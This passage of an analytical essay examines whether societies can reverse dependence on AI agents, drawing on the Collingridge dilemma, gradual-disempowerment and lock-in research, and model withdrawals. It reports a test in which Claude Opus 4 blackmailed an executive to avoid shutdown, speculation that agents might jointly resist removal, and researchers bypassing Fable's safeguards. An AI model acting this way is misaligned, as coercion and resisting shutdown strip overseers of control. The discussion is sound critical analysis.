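People who benefit from an arrangement also defend it. Unruh mentions the accusation that groups with something to lose from climate policy played up scientific uncertainty. A firm that supplies planning agents has the same reason to say that the link to burst pipes needs more study, and each month of study raises the cost of reversal.

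### Acting before the harm is clear

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they know, many other things depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

Suppose that on the first day, the city estimates a 5% chance that the agents' plans will cause the bursts. Going back to the old plans would cost €2 million and avoid €1.2 million of damage on average, so the city carries on. It gets proof in month 14, but by then correction would cost more than the damage it would prevent, so the city carries on again. Both choices are reasonable, and the city still suffers the full €24 million of damage.

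The city could try to learn sooner whether the agents are harmful. If they are, proof in month 6 would let it avoid €18 million of damage for €4 million, a gain of €14 million. With a 5% chance of harm, tests that brought the proof forward would be worth up to €700,000. The city could also keep reversal cheap, for instance by requiring contracts that it can cancel. If the agents are harmful, holding the cost of reversal at €2 million would gain the city €8 million in month 14, so with the same 5% chance, this is worth up to €400,000 at the start. Collingridge preferred keeping reversal cheap because he doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects reliably.

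Some corrections come late even when the warnings come early. Workers making the lead additive for petrol died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors publicly warned about the fuel the following year. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Abandoning the additive would still have been easy in the 1920s, but the companies selling it had more influence than the doctors.

### Could people lose the ability to correct AI?

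*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden takeover by AI. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of the work, that need disappears. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as political scientists have argued about governments funded mainly by oil.

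Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Countries face similar pressure from military rivals. Firms may also stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to do without AI later. AI companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

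A correction in one area may also weaken people in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of power could become "effectively irreversible" and might end in human extinction.

The break-even condition assumes that somebody can choose between correcting the agents and leaving them alone. That assumption fails in the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The harm continues indefinitely, so correction would be worth almost any sacrifice, but the people who suffer the harm no longer have the money or power to make the correction happen.

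The later steps of this argument have less support than the earlier ones. Companies do compete by automating work, and the colonoscopy study is some evidence that people can lose skills. The comparison with oil states is only an analogy, because those governments still need people to staff their armies and offices. The claim that losses of influence in the economy, culture and government would reinforce each other until nobody could reverse them is conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to track the process, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, but they don't measure it.

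People also have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots could make this harder by repeating people's opinions back to them. A chatbot learns what its users believe, and the users then treat its answers as independent evidence. Each user counts the same opinion twice, and the chatbot then learns from the users' updated beliefs.

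They model this with one AI and a group of people who are all trying to estimate some quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If N counts the people and the AI together, the group settles on a wrong answer when

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

With a hundred people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Confidence in this model grows with every round, unlike in an information cascade, so new evidence counts for less and less. However, the proof doesn't show how wrong the group will be, and even a slightly wrong answer counts as false. The threshold is also less alarming for large groups than it looks, because people usually give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows.

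Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had learned its views from the group. On four controversial topics, opinions converged near one extreme or the other. The simulated people had no new facts to check their views against, whereas real people usually do.

The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues examined more than 800,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. On moral, political and religious subjects, the variety of ideas in people's messages fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after all three model updates they could test. When they followed individual heavy users, all six estimates pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers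 say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may also ask about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them.

### Making it expensive to leave on purpose

Companies sometimes want their agents to be unable to back out of a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that abandoning it is impossible or costly. Commitments are often useful. For example, a supplier can safely start work for a customer that can't cancel. But other parties may believe a commitment only if no human can step in, which gives companies a reason to remove human control over their agents.

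Hammond and colleagues gave the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were out of action. It was meant to deter an attack, but a false alarm could have been disastrous. They warned that mistaken commitments by a few agents could spread through a network and do far more damage, though they noted that agents able to bind themselves in this way were not yet widespread.

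Suppliers already make it expensive for customers to leave. Cloud companies have charged customers to move their data to a competitor, and the European Union is banning these charges from January 2027. A supplier of AI agents could also make leaving expensive by keeping a customer's records in a format that only its own agents can read.

Whether an AI system would do this for its own sake is more speculative. In June 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and that he was having an affair. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. This was a deliberate attempt to make a shutdown more harmful to the executive, but the researchers had designed the story to leave the model few other ways to avoid one. A crude threat is also very different from slowly making a company dependent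 on an AI system.

Hammond and colleagues raise the possibility that agents that rely on each other might resist removal as a group, even if no single agent would. They call discussion of such group-level goals "necessarily quite speculative" and knew of no clear example among advanced AI agents.

### Reasons to expect recovery

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and resist, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they still underestimate that resistance. Jedlička argues that their scenario contains feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. People who expect AI to take their jobs or influence can organise long before it does, and conflict has reversed many trends in the past.

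This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends current trends in a straight line. But resistance doesn't guarantee correction, as leaded petrol shows. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that resistance might fail because AI could help governments predict and suppress protests. Jedlička's historical comparisons show that people have often changed how they use a technology, but they don't show that people will change how they use AI in time.

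Institutions have recovered from large automated errors. Share prices recovered within half an hour in the Flash Crash, and other brokers could handle orders when Knight Capital failed. From 2016, Australia's government claimed debts from welfare recipients using an automated method that averaged their income in a faulty way. After losing in court, it refunded about A$750 million and cancelled the remaining debts. Money could not repair all the harm. A royal commission heard from the families of recipients who had killed themselves.

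In all these cases, someone outside the failing system, such as a rival broker or a court, could step in. If most brokers and courts came to rely on agents running the same model, a single flaw could affect both the firm that needed help and those that might have provided it.

Competition between suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them. A city that dislikes its planning agents can hire another company's, especially if its records are in a common format. But competition doesn't make it easier to do without agents altogether, and that difficulty is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. If all the available agents rank pipes in the same flawed way, switching between them won't fix the problem.

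AI may also lower the cost of repair. Google reported in 2025 that a language model had written about three-quarters of the code changes in 39 software conversions, and developers estimated that it halved the time they needed. In the water example, halving the reversal cost would move the break-even point from month 14 to month 17. Slowing the cost's growth can matter as much. If the original cost doubled every year instead of every six months, the break-even point would move to month 18.

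AI is likely to help most with repair work inside an organisation, such as finding affected records and rewriting plans. It can't restore a flooded house or make a contractor give up a signed contract. An agent doing the repair may also share the flaw that caused the damage.

### What users lost when models disappeared

Sudden withdrawals of AI models give some evidence of how costly it is to stop using them. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and applied even to its foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

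The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models it tested could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the withdrawal did little to keep this ability from attackers.

Customers lost Fable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), but could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos was available only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix security flaws. Some US organisations got it back on 26 June, and flaws they would have found in the two weeks without it may have stayed open longer. No one seems to have published an estimate of how much money the interruption cost users.

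Fable returned with a new filter from Anthropic that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stopped harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then went to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that Fable also refused basic biology questions.

*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), a notice from the content-management company Cosmic, told customers that agents rerouted from Fable to Opus 4.8 would stay there unless somebody switched them back. A temporary replacement can become permanent if nobody remembers to undo it.

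The episode is a weak test of lock-in, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and few customers could have built much on it. It shows that many users could switch models quickly, but not that they could have managed without any model.

People can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend or a familiar colleague. For users who wanted GPT-4o's personality, GPT-5's better performance did not make up for losing it. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days and did not remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

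Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 is closer to a test of doing without AI, since there were few good alternatives. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Some of the recovery may have come from evading the ban, because Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, so the developers still knew how to work without it. A city whose last repair planner left ten years ago would probably take longer to recover.
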